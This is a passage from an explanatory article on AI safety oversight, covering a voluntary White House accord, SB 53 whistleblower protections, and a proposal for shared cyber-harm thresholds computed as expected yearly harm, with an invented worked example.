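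The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it directly, but a company that falsely tells customers it is following the accord might be sued for misstatement.

Staff can reveal what a company keeps from evaluators. SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection doesn't cover everyone at the company, and staff won't report a weak test if they believe it was good enough.

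### A common threshold

An evaluator also needs a threshold precise enough to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that all developers would share and a common way to measure them. Developers could still adopt stricter ones. Independent evaluators could start using the shared thresholds now, and a regulator could enforce them later.

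Researchers found that existing thresholds for cyberattacks are hard to compare. Anthropic had no such threshold after February 2026. Google's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. No other developer had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

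Anterola and colleagues would convert these rules into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, that is

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the total with the model and the total without it. They then multiply by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher than 1 for published weights, because anyone can copy those and remove their safeguards.

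Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of harm, for a total of $1 billion. With the model's help, they make 12,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the total to $1.8 billion. Ordinary public access to the model therefore adds $800 million of harm a year. If publishing the weights doubles that to $1.6 billion, a common threshold of $1 billion would let the developer offer public access but not publish the weights.

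Using this formula is clearer than asking whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems, and it gives developers some credit for restricting access. But developers still have an incentive to test weakly. If poor elicitation led testers to estimate a success rate of 2.4% instead of 3%, the estimated harm from publishing the weights would fall to $880 million and the model would pass. Experts who agree on the formula can still disagree about which success rate is right.

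The other inputs are also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of reported losses in 2024. Anterola and colleagues present their values for attack rates, success rates and release conditions as illustrations that better data should replace. They also warn against equating their yearly totals with the $1 billion in SB 53, because the law counts property damage from a single incident.

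For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to set any threshold. For automated AI research, they would measure the normal rate of AI progress and ask whether a new model had clearly sped it up, which avoids estimating harm. They think this threshold could already cover the rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But a developer might pass the threshold well before the faster progress became visible, so evaluators would still need to check how much research the company's models were doing internally.
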